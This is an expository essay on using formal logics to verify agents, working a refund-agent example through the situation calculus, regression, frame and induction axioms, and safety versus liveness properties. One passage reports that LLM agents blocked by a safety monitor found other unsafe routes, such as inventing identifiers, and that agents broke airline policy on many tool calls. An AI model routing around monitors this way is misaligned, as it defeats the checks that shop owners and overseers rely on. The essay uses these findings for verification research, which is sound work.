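# How the Choice of Logic Shapes What Can Be Proved About Agents

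## Four logics and one agent to test them on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a given property. Computer scientists developed it for programs and circuits, and they also apply it to agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions that change them. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading the results. To prove that an agent has a property, one must first describe both in a formal logic. Many logics could serve, and they differ in which properties they can express, which of those properties can be proved, and how much of the proving a computer can do alone.

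Customer service gives a practical reason to want such proofs. A common method is to put the company's policy into the model's instructions and trust the model to follow it. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checks on tool calls, reports a test of this method on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent had 26 billion parameters and no added protection, and 66.3% of its state-changing tool calls broke the airline's policy, read strictly. *interwhen* (2026) describes a check that could help. When the agent is about to cancel an order, a small function compares the refund's destination with the source of the original payment, and if they differ, the model receives a written objection. Such a function tests one call at a time, whereas a proof could cover every call the agent might make.

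### What a logical foundation fixes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a logic typically consists of a language together with a deductive system, a semantics or both. Proofs about agents need a language, a deductive system and a semantics.

The language is a grammar that determines which strings of symbols count as sentences. It is strict enough to remove ambiguities that are allowed in English. For example, "Refund if the parcel is late and the customer confirms or a manager approves" has two readings, and only one of them lets a manager approve a refund for a parcel that arrived on time. In a formal language, the writer has to use brackets to show which reading is meant.

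The semantics gives sentences their meaning through interpretations. An interpretation specifies a collection of objects and which of them each predicate is true of, and this determines whether longer sentences are true. An argument is valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The deductive system is a set of rules for deriving sentences from other sentences based only on their form, so a computer can check a derivation without any information about what "refund" means.

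A deductive system is sound if it derives only valid arguments. If a sound system derives "some order has a refund" from "order o1 has a refund", then no interpretation makes the premise true and the conclusion false. A system is complete if it derives every valid argument. "Order o1 has a refund" is true in every interpretation where "every order has a refund" is true, so a complete system can derive the first sentence from the second.

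A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a sentence built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case by checking all 2ⁿ rows of its truth table, where n is the number of basic sentences. First-order logic, in which "for all" and "there exists" range over objects only, has sound and complete rules, yet Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides validity in it. A program that lists derivations one by one will eventually reach a derivation of any valid argument, but it may search forever if the argument is invalid.

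### Four foundations

The situation calculus began with McCarthy's (1963) *Situations, actions, and causal laws*, which set out a formal account of situations, causality, and the possibility and effects of actions. He meant it for the Advice Taker, a program that was to decide what to do by reasoning. In the calculus that grew out of this memo, a situation is a history of actions, and regression determines what holds in it by working back step by step to the starting situation. The typical tools are the programming language Golog and its concurrent extension ConGolog, which both take their basic actions from a situation calculus description of the domain.

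Temporal logics add operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Philosophers led by Arthur Prior developed them in the 1950s and 1960s to study tense. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) adapted a tense logic to verify programs, especially those that run side by side. The typical tool is a model checker such as SPIN or NuSMV, which automatically explores the states of a model and reports a run that violates the specification if it finds one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for LLM agents.

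Higher-order logic lets "for all" range over properties and functions as well as objects, so a single sentence can cover every policy or every program. Its standard form is the simple theory of types, which Church published in 1940. People work in it using software called proof assistants. A person writes the proof, often with automatic help, and a small trusted core of the software checks each step. The main examples are Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light.

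Dependent type theory, which Per Martin-Löf developed from the early 1970s, expresses programs and proofs in one language. A type can depend on a value, so a programmer can define a type of refund that must carry evidence of the customer's confirmation. A proof is an object, and checking it means checking its type. Proof assistants based on dependent type theory include Agda, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

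Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen (2021), in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming*, observed that model checking was common in agent research but theorem proving, with either family of proof assistants, was nearly absent. They thought this was partly because model checking was already an established success when the field began to grow quickly. This has changed a little since then, and *interwhen* now uses Lean as its verification language. But Dantas and colleagues still find theorem proving confined to agents whose plans are executable code.

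### The refund agent

Running one example through several logics has a precedent. In *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) wrote the same seller agent in six agent languages, including ConGolog. The agent starts with 1,000 oranges. If it has enough in stock, it accepts an offer of 2 euros or more, refuses an offer of 1 euro or less, and otherwise proposes the mean of the offer and 2 euros. They used only features that all six languages share, so the example is easy to follow but shows little of what each language does best.

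The refund agent is about as small, and its properties are less even-handed. It handles refund requests for an online shop with any number of orders. Each order o has a price, price(o), in whole dollars. Four kinds of event can happen:

- request(o): the customer asks for a refund on order o.
- confirm(o,x): the customer confirms the amount x for order o.
- refund(o,x): the agent pays back x on order o.
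- refuse(o): the agent turns down the request on order o.

Amounts are positive whole numbers. Write refunded(o) for the sum of all refunds on o so far, which is 0 at the start. The shop's rule permits refund(o,x) only under two conditions:

1. confirm(o,x) has already occurred.
2. refunded(o) + x ≤ price(o).

"The check" is a test of both conditions before each payment. The rule allows requests, confirmations and refusals at any time. A state records the running total and the confirmed amounts for every order, along with the latest event. A state is reachable if some finite sequence of permitted events leads to it from the start. A run is a complete sequence of states, which may be infinite.

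Let price(o1) be 50, and let the customer request a refund and confirm 40. The agent may now pay 40. It may not pay 40 a second time, because the total would be 80, and it may not pay the remaining 10, because the customer never confirmed 10.

| Property | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A | After request(o1), confirm(o1,40), refund(o1,40), the amount refunded on o1 is 40. | Outcome |
| B | In every reachable state, for any number of orders, refunded(o) ≤ price(o) for each order o. | Invariant |
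| C | No refund(o,x) occurs without an earlier confirm(o,x). | Ordering |
| D | After every request(o) there eventually comes a refund on o or a refuse(o). | Progress |
| E | At no moment have there been more refunds than confirmations, counting all orders together. | Count |
| F | Every program whose refunds all pass through the check satisfies B. | Claim about all programs |

### Invariants, safety and progress

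Early program verification dealt with statements like Property A, in which a program has a definite start, takes some steps and produces a result. Pnueli objected that this approach ignores operating systems and other programs that normally don't halt. A customer-service agent is also such a program, and most of the properties a shop wants it to have concern whole runs.

Property B is an invariant, a property that holds in every reachable state. The standard proof is by induction, which shows that the property holds at the start and that every permitted event preserves it. The proof for B is short and doesn't depend on the number of orders. At the start, refunded(o) is 0. Requests, confirmations and refusals don't change the totals, and condition 2 allows a refund only if it keeps the total within the price.

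The shop's rule does not imply property E. Suppose again that price(o1) = 50, and that confirm(o1,20) is followed by refund(o1,20) twice. Each refund meets both conditions, since the customer confirmed 20 and the total refunded is only 40, but two refunds on one confirmation violate E. To satisfy E, an agent has to be stricter than the rule, for instance by keeping a list of unused confirmations and removing one with each refund.

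Even for this stricter agent, induction on E fails, because E allows a state in which the two counts are equal and the list still has an entry. One more refund from that state would break E. Induction does work on the stronger property that refunds plus unused confirmations equal confirmations. Every event preserves this equation, and E follows from it. Pnueli remarks that one usually has to generalize a property before induction will work.

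B, C and E are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. D is a progress property, usually called a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made these informal descriptions precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such runs.

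- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

For C, the fatal beginning ends with the first refund that lacks a confirmation. D has no fatal beginning, since the agent can always refuse whatever requests are still open. Adding a deadline, as in "the agent answers every request within ten events", would make D a safety property, because once a request has gone ten events without an answer, no later event can undo the violation.

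Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. If S is the smallest safety property that contains a property P, then P is the intersection of S and the set L of runs that are in P or outside S. A short topological argument shows that L is a liveness property.

The distinction matters because the two kinds need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, while a progress proof needs a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever. For example, if the agent answers the oldest request first, each answer reduces the number of open requests ahead of any given one until none remain. The proof must also assume that the agent keeps answering, much as Pnueli assumes a fair scheduler that never delays a ready process indefinitely. This match between kinds of property and kinds of proof was first known from experience.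 Alpern and Schneider (1986) gave it a formal basis in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, using automata that read infinite runs.

The properties also differ in how they can be enforced. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that checks whether a proposed tool call, added to the run so far, would keep the agent within its rules, such as authenticating a user before opening sensitive data. Such a monitor can hold the refund agent to C, but it cannot enforce D by blocking calls, because no single call violates D. Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy. Hillel Wayne points out in the newsletter Computer Things that a system that does nothing satisfies all of them. A refund agent that never pays anyone satisfies B, C and E.

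Property F concerns every program at once, so it is not a set of runs. This generality makes it especially useful for LLM agents, because nobody can write out an LLM's behaviour as a short program and prove B of it. If the payment tool runs the check before every refund, F applies to the agent whatever the LLM does.

### Stating, proving, and describing the real agent

For each logic and each property, we need to know whether the logic can state the property, whether a person or machine can find a proof of it, and whether that proof is about the real agent. A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others.

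The first question is what a logic can state. A propositional temporal logic, whose basic sentences have no inner structure, can state B for order o1, or for o1 and o2 together, but it has no way to express "for every order". A richer language is not always better. Pnueli knew that explicit variables for moments in time would let him express any dependence on time, but he restricted himself to see how much the useful properties need. An invariant such as B needs one time variable ("at every t"). D needs two ("for every t there is a later t′"), and he thought a rule that one user's request may not overtake another's needed four.

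Most propositional temporal logics are decidable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* explains, while temporal logics with quantifiers over objects are typically highly undecidable. When time runs through the natural numbers and the set of objects is fixed, even a logic limited to two variables and one-place predicates has no complete proof system that a computer could apply. So the quantifier that lets us state B for all orders also removes the guarantee that an algorithm can settle every such question. B itself is still easy to prove by the earlier induction, but someone has to find that induction, and for harder properties finding one can be most of the work.

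A flawless proof can still be about the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which a formal language is a mathematical model of natural language, roughly as a collection of point masses is a model of physical objects. Such a model keeps some features and drops others. The 66.3% violation rate in *NOMOS* falls to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the confirmation clause, for the same calls by the same agent. Whoever formalizes that clause has to pick a reading, and no proof can show whether it is the one the airline meant.

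The same trouble arises when LLMs write the formulas. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark 96.1% of LLM translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, were grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. The models tested are now old, and current ones probably do better. But at any error rate, a sound model checker applied to a wrong formula gives false assurance.

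The description of the agent's surroundings can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues also discuss a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents whose direct route was blocked found other unsafe routes, for example by making up identifiers. The refund agent could fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the shop's payment service times out and the software sends refund(o1,40) a second time without reporting it to the check. The model records one refund, but the customer receives 80 dollars on a 50-dollar order, even though the proof of B contains no mistake.

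## The situation calculus: describing an agent's actions and computing their outcomes

Under Property A, a single refund of 40 dollars on order o1 brings its total to 40. This is harder to derive from axioms than it looks, because the axioms must specify both what each event changes and what it leaves unchanged.

### Situations, fluents and preconditions

The situation calculus divides the things it describes into objects (here orders and amounts of money), actions and situations. The constant S0 names the initial situation, in which nothing has happened yet. If a is an action and s a situation, then do(a,s) is the situation that results from performing a in s. Three situations matter for property A:

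- s1 = do(request(o1), S0)
- s2 = do(confirm(o1,40), s1)
- s3 = do(refund(o1,40), s2)

If the customer asks about o1 and then o2, or about o2 and then o1, the shop's records end up the same, but the two histories are different situations. Situations therefore form a tree whose branches never merge, as Soutchanski (2025) explains in *Lecture 1*. McCarthy originally used "situation" to mean a complete state of the world at an instant, and Ray Reiter later redefined it as a history. McCarthy began the discussion with "a grumble about the title" when Levesque, Pirri and Reiter submitted *Foundations for the Situation Calculus* to a journal with open review.

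Facts that can change from one situation to the next are called fluents, a word McCarthy took from Newton. A fluent is a predicate or function whose last argument is a situation. The refund agent needs three of them:

- refunded(o,s) is the total paid back on order o.
- Confirmed(o,x,s) is true if the customer has confirmed the amount x for o.
- Pending(o,s) is true if a request on o is waiting for an answer.

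The price of an order never changes, so price(o) has no situation argument.

A special predicate, Poss(a,s), is true when action a is possible in s. The author of the axioms writes one precondition axiom for each action. For refunds it is the shop's rule, with "≡" for "if and only if" and "∧" for "and":

Poss(refund(o,x), s) ≡ Confirmed(o,x,s) ∧ refunded(o,s) + x ≤ price(o)

Requests, confirmations and refusals are always possible. The tree also contains histories that break the rule, such as a second refund(o1,40) after s3. A situation is executable if every action in it was possible when it occurred, and the reachable states are the states of executable situations.

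### The frame problem

The obvious next step is to write down what each action does. A refund adds to the total:

refunded(o, do(refund(o,x), s)) = refunded(o,s) + x

Property A still does not follow if we add that all totals are 0 in S0. The effect axiom gives refunded(o1,s3) = refunded(o1,s2) + 40, but no axiom connects the total in s2 with the total in S0. In some interpretations of these axioms, a customer's request raises the total by 7 dollars. To exclude these interpretations, we need frame axioms, which state what actions do not change. Here, they state that requests and confirmations do not change any totals, and that a refund on one order does not change the totals on other orders.

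McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. Philosophers later broadened the term to cover how a mind manages to consider only what is relevant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* recounts. The technical problem is partly the number of frame axioms needed. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, put it at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. An agent with 50 tools and 200 changeable facts would need about 20,000 frame axioms, and a person would have to write every one.

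Reiter published his solution in 1991, building on earlier work that included Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990). It collects everything that can change a given fluent and then assumes that the collection is complete. For the total refunded, the only cause of change is a refund on the same order, so the completeness assumption is:

refunded(o, do(a,s)) ≠ refunded(o,s) → ∃x a = refund(o,x)

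If the total changed, then the action was a refund of some amount x on that order. Combining this with the effect axiom gives the successor state axiom for refunded, where "∨" means "or" and "¬" means "not":

refunded(o, do(a,s)) = n ≡ ∃x (a = refund(o,x) ∧ n = refunded(o,s) + x) ∨ (n = refunded(o,s) ∧ ¬∃x a = refund(o,x))

The new total is n if the action was a refund that brought it to n, or if it was n already and the action was not a refund on o. The variable a ranges over all actions, so this one axiom replaces all the frame axioms for refunded. The other two fluents get axioms of the same shape:

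Confirmed(o,x, do(a,s)) ≡ a = confirm(o,x) ∨ Confirmed(o,x,s)

Pending(o, do(a,s)) ≡ a = request(o) ∨ (Pending(o,s) ∧ a ≠ refuse(o) ∧ ¬∃x a = refund(o,x))

No action makes Confirmed false again, which is why the shop's rule does not imply property E.

The agent with 50 tools and 200 facts now needs 50 precondition axioms and 200 successor state axioms. It also needs unique names axioms, which state that a confirmation is never the same action as a refund and that two refunds are the same action only if their orders and amounts match. The successor state axioms are generally short. Lespérance (2024) notes in *Reasoning about Actions in the Situation Calculus* that the length of each one is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, and most actions affect few fluents.

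A basic action theory consists of the precondition axioms, the successor state axioms, the unique names axioms, a description of S0, and general axioms about the tree of situations. One of the general axioms is an induction principle that cannot be stated in first-order logic, but proving Property A does not require it.

### Regression: working back to the start

To prove property A, start from the question "refunded(o1,s3) = 40?" and remove one action at a time.

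1. The last action is refund(o1,40). Put it into the successor state axiom with n = 40. By the unique names axioms, x must be 40, and the part of the axiom for actions other than refunds is false. What remains is 40 = refunded(o1,s2) + 40, or refunded(o1,s2) = 0.
2. The action before that is confirm(o1,40). It is not a refund, so the question becomes refunded(o1,s1) = 0.
3. The first action is request(o1), which is not a refund either. The question becomes refunded(o1,S0) = 0.

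The description of S0 contains "refunded(o,S0) = 0 for every order o", so the answer is yes.

The same method checks whether the history is executable. Poss(refund(o1,40), s2) becomes Confirmed(o1,40,s2) ∧ refunded(o1,s2) + 40 ≤ price(o1). The first conjunct is true because of the confirmation in s2, and the second regresses to 0 + 40 ≤ 50, which also holds. For a second refund of 40 after s3, the inequality regresses to 80 ≤ 50, which is false, so that history is not executable.

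Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that regression gives the right answer for every regressable sentence. Let D be a basic action theory, W a regressable sentence and R[W] the result of regressing it. Then D entails W if and only if the description of S0 and the unique names axioms together entail R[W]. The rest of D, including the induction principle, is not needed once W has been rewritten.

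*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) lists the conditions that make a formula regressable. Every situation in the formula must be S0 followed by a definite list of actions, and every Poss must name the type of action. The formula may not quantify over situations or compare them for equality or order. Soutchanski states the theorem for sentences whose fluents are all predicates. The refund agent fits if we replace the function with a predicate Refunded(o,n,s), meaning that the total on o is n, and the steps above stay essentially the same.

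Regressable formulas can quantify over objects. For example, "In s3, every order has refunded(o,s3) ≤ price(o)" is regressable however many orders the shop has. Property B is not regressable, because it concerns every reachable situation, and neither are C, D and E, because they range over whole histories.

Pirri and Reiter's other main result is that a basic action theory is satisfiable if and only if its description of S0 and its unique names axioms are satisfiable together. This matters because a contradictory theory entails every sentence, so a proof of property A from it would be worthless. When fluents are predicates, the result holds because each successor state axiom defines a fluent's next value from current values, so any consistent description of S0 can be extended up the tree of situations one action at a time. But a consistent theory can still be wrong, for example if one of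 its axioms says that refunds lower the total.

Regression can also make formulas grow exponentially. The right-hand side of the axiom for refunded mentions the old total twice, so twenty steps without simplification would produce over a million copies. When the actions are fully specified, as in property A, the unique names axioms remove the extra copies at each step. For long histories, one can instead use progression, which updates the description of the world after each action. The final question is still one of first-order logic, which is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if there are finitely many objects and the initial information is complete, and *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories* (2024) proves that it remains decidable when the theory includes clocks.

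*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) calls regression the most crucial theorem-proving tool of the situation calculus and extends it to formulas about obligations. An extension like this would suit the refund agent, since a request plausibly creates an obligation to answer.

### Starting without full information

The description of the initial situation, S0, can be any set of first-order sentences about it and may leave things open, whereas a state machine starts in a particular state. In Soutchanski's student records example, Sue is enrolled in C100 or C200, but the description doesn't specify which. In his blocks world, an unnamed block is on top of D, and no axiom limits how many blocks exist.

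Suppose the refund agent takes over a case from a colleague whose notes are hard to read. Either 10 or 20 dollars has already gone back on o1, and the price is 50. In place of a single value, the description of S0 contains:

refunded(o1,S0) = 10 ∨ refunded(o1,S0) = 20

If the customer now confirms 30, regression reduces whether the agent can pay it to whether refunded(o1,S0) + 30 ≤ 50. This is true in both cases, so the refund is provably possible. If the customer confirms 40 instead, the total would be 50 or 60, so the theory entails neither that the refund is possible nor that it is impossible.

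A state machine with two starting states could represent the two cases. This stops working well when the shop can have any number of orders and we know only that some of them have earlier refunds. The single sentence "some order other than o1 has a refund" covers infinitely many starting states, and regression handles it without listing them.

### What the agent knows

In the last example, the person writing the axioms lacks information. To reason about what the agent itself knows, Robert Moore adapted the possible worlds of modal logic, and Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque later combined his idea with Reiter's solution. They add a fluent K(s′,s), which is true if the agent in situation s thinks it might be in s′. The agent knows φ in s if φ holds in every s′ with K(s′,s). This requires several possible starting situations besides S0.

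Give the refund agent a tool lookup(o) that reads the total from the shop's records. Adapting an axiom from Lespérance and colleagues to this tool gives:

K(s″, do(a,s)) ≡ ∃s′ (K(s′,s) ∧ s″ = do(a,s′) ∧ Poss(a,s′) ∧ ∀o (a = lookup(o) → refunded(o,s′) = refunded(o,s)))

After any action, the agent considers possible the results of doing that action in each situation it considered possible before. If the action was a lookup, it also rules out the situations in which the total differs from the real one. Suppose the earlier refund on o1 was 10 dollars, but the agent considers both 10 and 20 possible. After confirm(o1,40) it still considers both possible, so it doesn't know whether it may pay. After lookup(o1) only 10 is left, so it knows that refund(o1,40) is possible. The existing axiom for refunded needs no revision, because it already implies that a lookup leaves the total unchanged.

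K has a successor state axiom like any other fluent, so regression also works for questions about knowledge, as Kelly and Pearce (2015) note in extending the approach to agents that do not see every event. The axiom above assumes that the agent notices everything that happens, which is false if a human clerk can also issue refunds. Lespérance and colleagues consider a cautious alternative in which the agent allows for any number of unseen actions at every step, but they warn that it would generally leave agents knowing too little. The refund agent, for example, would have to allow for a clerk's payment right after each lookup. Their own example, a system for scheduling meetings, avoids the problem because only one agent can change each person's calendar.

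### Programs in Golog and ConGolog

A basic action theory determines which refunds are possible, but not which ones the agent makes. For that one needs a program. Golog, which Levesque, Reiter and colleagues introduced in *Golog* (1997), has the usual sequences, conditionals, loops and procedures, and also some constructs that leave choices open. The program δ1 | δ2 does either δ1 or δ2, and πx.δ picks some x and does δ with it. A test φ? succeeds only if φ holds. Here is a procedure for answering a request:

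```
proc answer(o)
  if ∃x (Confirmed(o,x) ∧ refunded(o) + x ≤ price(o))
  then πx. refund(o,x)
  else refuse(o)
endProc
```

The formula Do(δ,s,s′) means that program δ, started in s, can legally finish in s′. It is an abbreviation, and one expands it by following the structure of the program:

- For an action a, it is Poss(a,s) ∧ s′ = do(a,s).
- For a test φ?, it is φ(s) ∧ s′ = s.
- For δ1; δ2, it is ∃s″ (Do(δ1,s,s″) ∧ Do(δ2,s″,s′)).
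- For δ1 | δ2, it is Do(δ1,s,s′) ∨ Do(δ2,s,s′).
- For πx.δ, it is ∃x Do(δ,s,s′).

If answer(o1) runs in s2, just after the customer has confirmed 40, its condition is true. The only x for which refund(o1,x) is possible is 40, so Do(answer(o1),s2,s′) holds only for s′ = s3. If the procedure runs again from s3, it can only refuse. If the customer had confirmed both 25 and 40 before any payment, the procedure could end in either of two situations, and the programmer would have left the choice to the interpreter.

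The interpreter searches for a sequence of actions that provably completes the program, and it backtracks when a test or precondition fails. The more choices the program leaves open, the closer this is to planning than to running an ordinary program. Repeating a program any number of times is harder to define, because first-order logic cannot express "after some finite number of steps". In *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque define it in second-order logic by quantifying over sets of pairs of situations.

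The language ConGolog adds features that a customer-service agent needs. Two programs can run side by side with their actions interleaved, one program can have priority over another, and an interrupt starts a program whenever a condition becomes true. If a program's next action is impossible, that program waits while others continue. Outside events, such as a customer's requests and confirmations, form their own program that runs beside the agent's. The refund agent could then be a single interrupt that runs answer(o) whenever Pending(o) is true for some order o.

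In this version, the interrupt can fire right after the request, before the customer has confirmed anything, and the agent then refuses. Nothing in the theory prevents this, so the programmer has to make the agent wait for a confirmation and decide what happens if none comes.

An agent like this never finishes, so no s′ satisfies Do. ConGolog therefore uses a predicate Trans(δ,s,δ′,s′), which holds if one step of δ in s can lead to s′ with δ′ left to run. A second predicate, Final(δ,s), holds if δ may stop in s. Since Trans takes programs as arguments, its axioms quantify over programs, which is one reason to encode ConGolog in a higher-order system such as PVS.

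### When the axioms leave something out

Regression correctly determines what follows from the axioms, but whether its answers are true of the shop depends largely on the completeness assumption. Soutchanski says Reiter's approach solves the frame problem "sometimes", namely for simple actions that happen one at a time, have a single definite outcome and have no hidden indirect effects.

Under the successor state axiom, refund(o1,40) raises the total by exactly 40, but a real payment call may fail, succeed in part or take effect later. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes following each tool call with a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown depending on whether the intended effect occurred. In the situation calculus, this check would be a sensing action like lookup. The theory would also need separate actions for a payment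 that succeeds and one that fails, because otherwise the axiom already implies that the money arrived. The paper also warns that an overly strict check can trigger retries when an update is merely slow. Such a retry could make a refund agent pay twice.

Indirect effects cause a different difficulty, known as the ramification problem. In Lespérance's example, painting an object also paints its parts. If the shop sells bundles, a refund on a bundle might count as a refund on each order inside it. The axiom for refunded is then wrong, even if another axiom in the theory connects bundles to orders. Fangzhen Lin and Reiter showed how to compile some such constraints into the successor state axioms. According to Soutchanski, this is manageable when the dependencies contain no cycles, but difficult for arbitrary constraints.

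Preconditions have a similar weakness, called the qualification problem. Lespérance lists things that might stop a car from starting, including a potato in the tailpipe. A refund can fail because the customer's card has expired or the payment service is down, and the precondition axiom includes neither condition. This is harmless for property B, since a failed payment cannot push a total above the price, but it could matter a great deal for property D, because the agent may count on a payment it cannot make.

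The most serious gap arises when an axiom omits an action that affects its fluent. Suppose a customer's bank can take money back from the shop through a chargeback. If the axiom writer later adds chargeback(o,x) to the list of actions but forgets to revise the axiom for refunded, the theory entails that chargebacks leave the total unchanged, because the axiom covers every action that is not a refund. The theory would then let the agent pay 40 dollars on an order whose full price the bank had already recovered. Schubert noted a similar limit in 1990, when there was no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents in a given domain.

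Ji (2026) points out in *Reconfigurable Action Theories* that an action theory normally fixes its vocabulary and laws in advance, whereas the software around an LLM agent can load tools and change policies while the agent is running, so the list of actions may change. He therefore treats loading and unloading a module as actions. The laws in force before such an action determine whether it is possible and what it directly does, and the laws in force afterwards determine its indirect consequences. As a result, loading a tool can change existing facts before the tool is used, and unloading and reloading a module may not restore the earlier state.

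Ji compared finite models of this kind with recorded runs of three agent systems, including OpenHands. His theories use a different action language from Reiter's and assume a finite set of named objects, so they don't allow an unlimited number of orders, as the situation calculus does. They also depend on each module's author to describe correctly what its tools do. If a shop loads a tool for goodwill credits, someone still has to realize that a credit on o1 should count towards refunded(o1).

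## Why statements about every reachable situation need more than first-order logic

Regression starts from a specific last action, so it cannot settle property B, which covers every situation the shop can reach. Proving B requires the induction principle, which the proof of A did not need. This principle is stated in second-order logic, which quantifies over properties as well as objects.

### The induction axiom

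The situation calculus usually passes for a first-order formalism, and nearly all of its axioms are first-order. The exception is one of the foundational axioms, which describe the tree of situations and are the same in every domain. Lin (2014), in *A First-Order Semantics for Golog and ConGolog under a Second-Order Induction Axiom*, lists three:

- S0 ≠ do(a,s). No action leads back to the start.
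- do(a1,s1) = do(a2,s2) → a1 = a2 ∧ s1 = s2. Different histories are different situations.
- ∀P [P(S0) ∧ ∀a,s (P(s) → P(do(a,s))) → ∀s P(s)]. If S0 has a property and every action preserves it, then every situation has it.

Some further first-order axioms define s < s′, which means that the history s is an earlier part of the history s′.

In the induction axiom, P ranges over all properties of situations, whether or not any formula expresses them. One such property is being finitely many actions away from S0. S0 has this property, and performing one more action preserves it, so the axiom excludes any situation that lacks it.

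To see what goes wrong without the axiom, give the shop a flag, Frozen(s), that is false at S0 and that no action changes. Its successor state axiom is Frozen(do(a,s)) ≡ Frozen(s). Obviously the flag is never true, but the first-order axioms do not imply this. Here is an interpretation that satisfies all of them:

1. Take the ordinary tree that grows from S0, with the flag false everywhere.
2. Beside it, put a second tree that grows from a situation r. This r is not S0, and no action leads to it.
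3. Make the flag true at r and in every situation that follows r.

The description of the initial situation concerns only S0, so it still holds. The flag keeps its value across every action in both trees, and different histories are still different situations. But the statement "the flag is false in every situation" does not hold.

Restricting the question to situations that come after S0 does not help. The axioms for < determine what precedes S0 and what precedes do(a,s), but r is neither S0 nor a situation of the form do(a,s), so an interpretation can place S0 before r. Property B fails in the same way if r is a situation in which the shop has refunded 60 dollars on a 50-dollar order. This r even counts as executable, because its history contains no action that could have broken the rule.

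### What a first-order schema recovers

The usual first-order substitute for the axiom is a schema. It drops the quantifier over P and supplies a separate axiom for each formula φ(s) of the language:

φ(S0) ∧ ∀a,s (φ(s) → φ(do(a,s))) → ∀s φ(s)

One instance of the schema is enough to prove that the flag is false in every situation. If φ(s) is ¬Frozen(s), both premises are true and the conclusion follows, so the interpretation with the second tree no longer satisfies the axioms. In general, the schema can prove every result that has a proof by induction on a property that a formula of the language expresses.

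The first-order induction schema does not guarantee that every situation is finitely many actions away from S0. First-order logic is compact, meaning that a set of sentences has an interpretation whenever every finite part of it has one. We can add a new name c and infinitely many sentences: c is more than 0 actions away from S0, more than 1 action away, more than 2, and so on. Any finite number of these are true together if c is a long enough ordinary history. By compactness, some interpretation makes all of them true along with every instance of the schema, and in it no finite number of actions leads from S0 to c. So no formula can express "finitely many actions away from S0", since the schema would then apply to that formula and exclude c. Arithmetic has the same gap. The second-order Peano axioms have only one model, while the first-order version also has models with nonstandard numbers,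 as Pearce (2009) points out in *Regression and Induction on Situations*.

In practice, the difference shows up when the vocabulary grows. Proving property E for the stricter agent requires running counts of refunds and confirmations, which none of the three fluents holds. An author who adds counters must also extend the schema to formulas that mention them, whereas the second-order axiom already covers these formulas. However, under the standard reading of "for all P", no proof system that a computer could apply derives everything the second-order axiom implies.

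### Proving property B

Let P(s) be the property "if s is executable, then refunded(o,s) ≤ price(o) for every order o". Property B is ∀s P(s), and the induction axiom splits it into two parts.

At S0 every total is 0, and no price is below 0, so P(S0) holds.

For the other part, suppose that P(s) holds and that do(a,s) is executable. Then s is executable and a is possible in s. One step of regression turns refunded(o,do(a,s)) ≤ price(o) into a condition on s:

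∃x (a = refund(o,x) ∧ refunded(o,s) + x ≤ price(o)) ∨ (¬∃x a = refund(o,x) ∧ refunded(o,s) ≤ price(o))

If a is a refund of x on o, the precondition axiom gives refunded(o,s) + x ≤ price(o), as the left side requires. If a is any other action, the right side requires refunded(o,s) ≤ price(o), which follows from P(s).

Once the induction axiom has split the problem, all the remaining work is first-order. Lin and Reiter proved this for any invariant that concerns one situation at a time. One regresses the invariant through an arbitrary possible action and checks that the result follows from the invariant in the previous situation. This only tests whether the property is inductive, so a true invariant such as property E can fail, and someone then has to find a stronger property that passes.

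In *Property Persistence in the Situation Calculus*, Kelly and Pearce automate this search using only first-order reasoning. Their method starts with the desired property φ and repeatedly strengthens it. Each round adds the requirement that the current formula still holds after any one possible action, and regression turns this requirement into a formula about the present situation. If a round adds nothing new, the process has reached a fixpoint. The resulting formula is true in exactly those situations from which φ can never fail, so the last step is to check whether it holds at S0. If φ states that a goal is unmet, the method can also show that the goal is unreachable.

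For B the method stops in the first round, because B is already inductive. For E it never stops. Let r be the number of refunds, k the number of confirmations and u the number of unused confirmations, and ignore prices. The starting formula is r ≤ k. The first round adds "if u ≥ 1 then r + 1 ≤ k", because the agent could use a confirmation to make another refund. The second round adds "if u ≥ 2 then r + 2 ≤ k", and so on. These formulas approach r + u ≤ k, which is inductive and follows directly from the equation used earlier, but no finite number of rounds reaches it. The method always stops when there are finitely many actions and objects, but it may never stop when the number of orders is unlimited.

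### Programs that repeat

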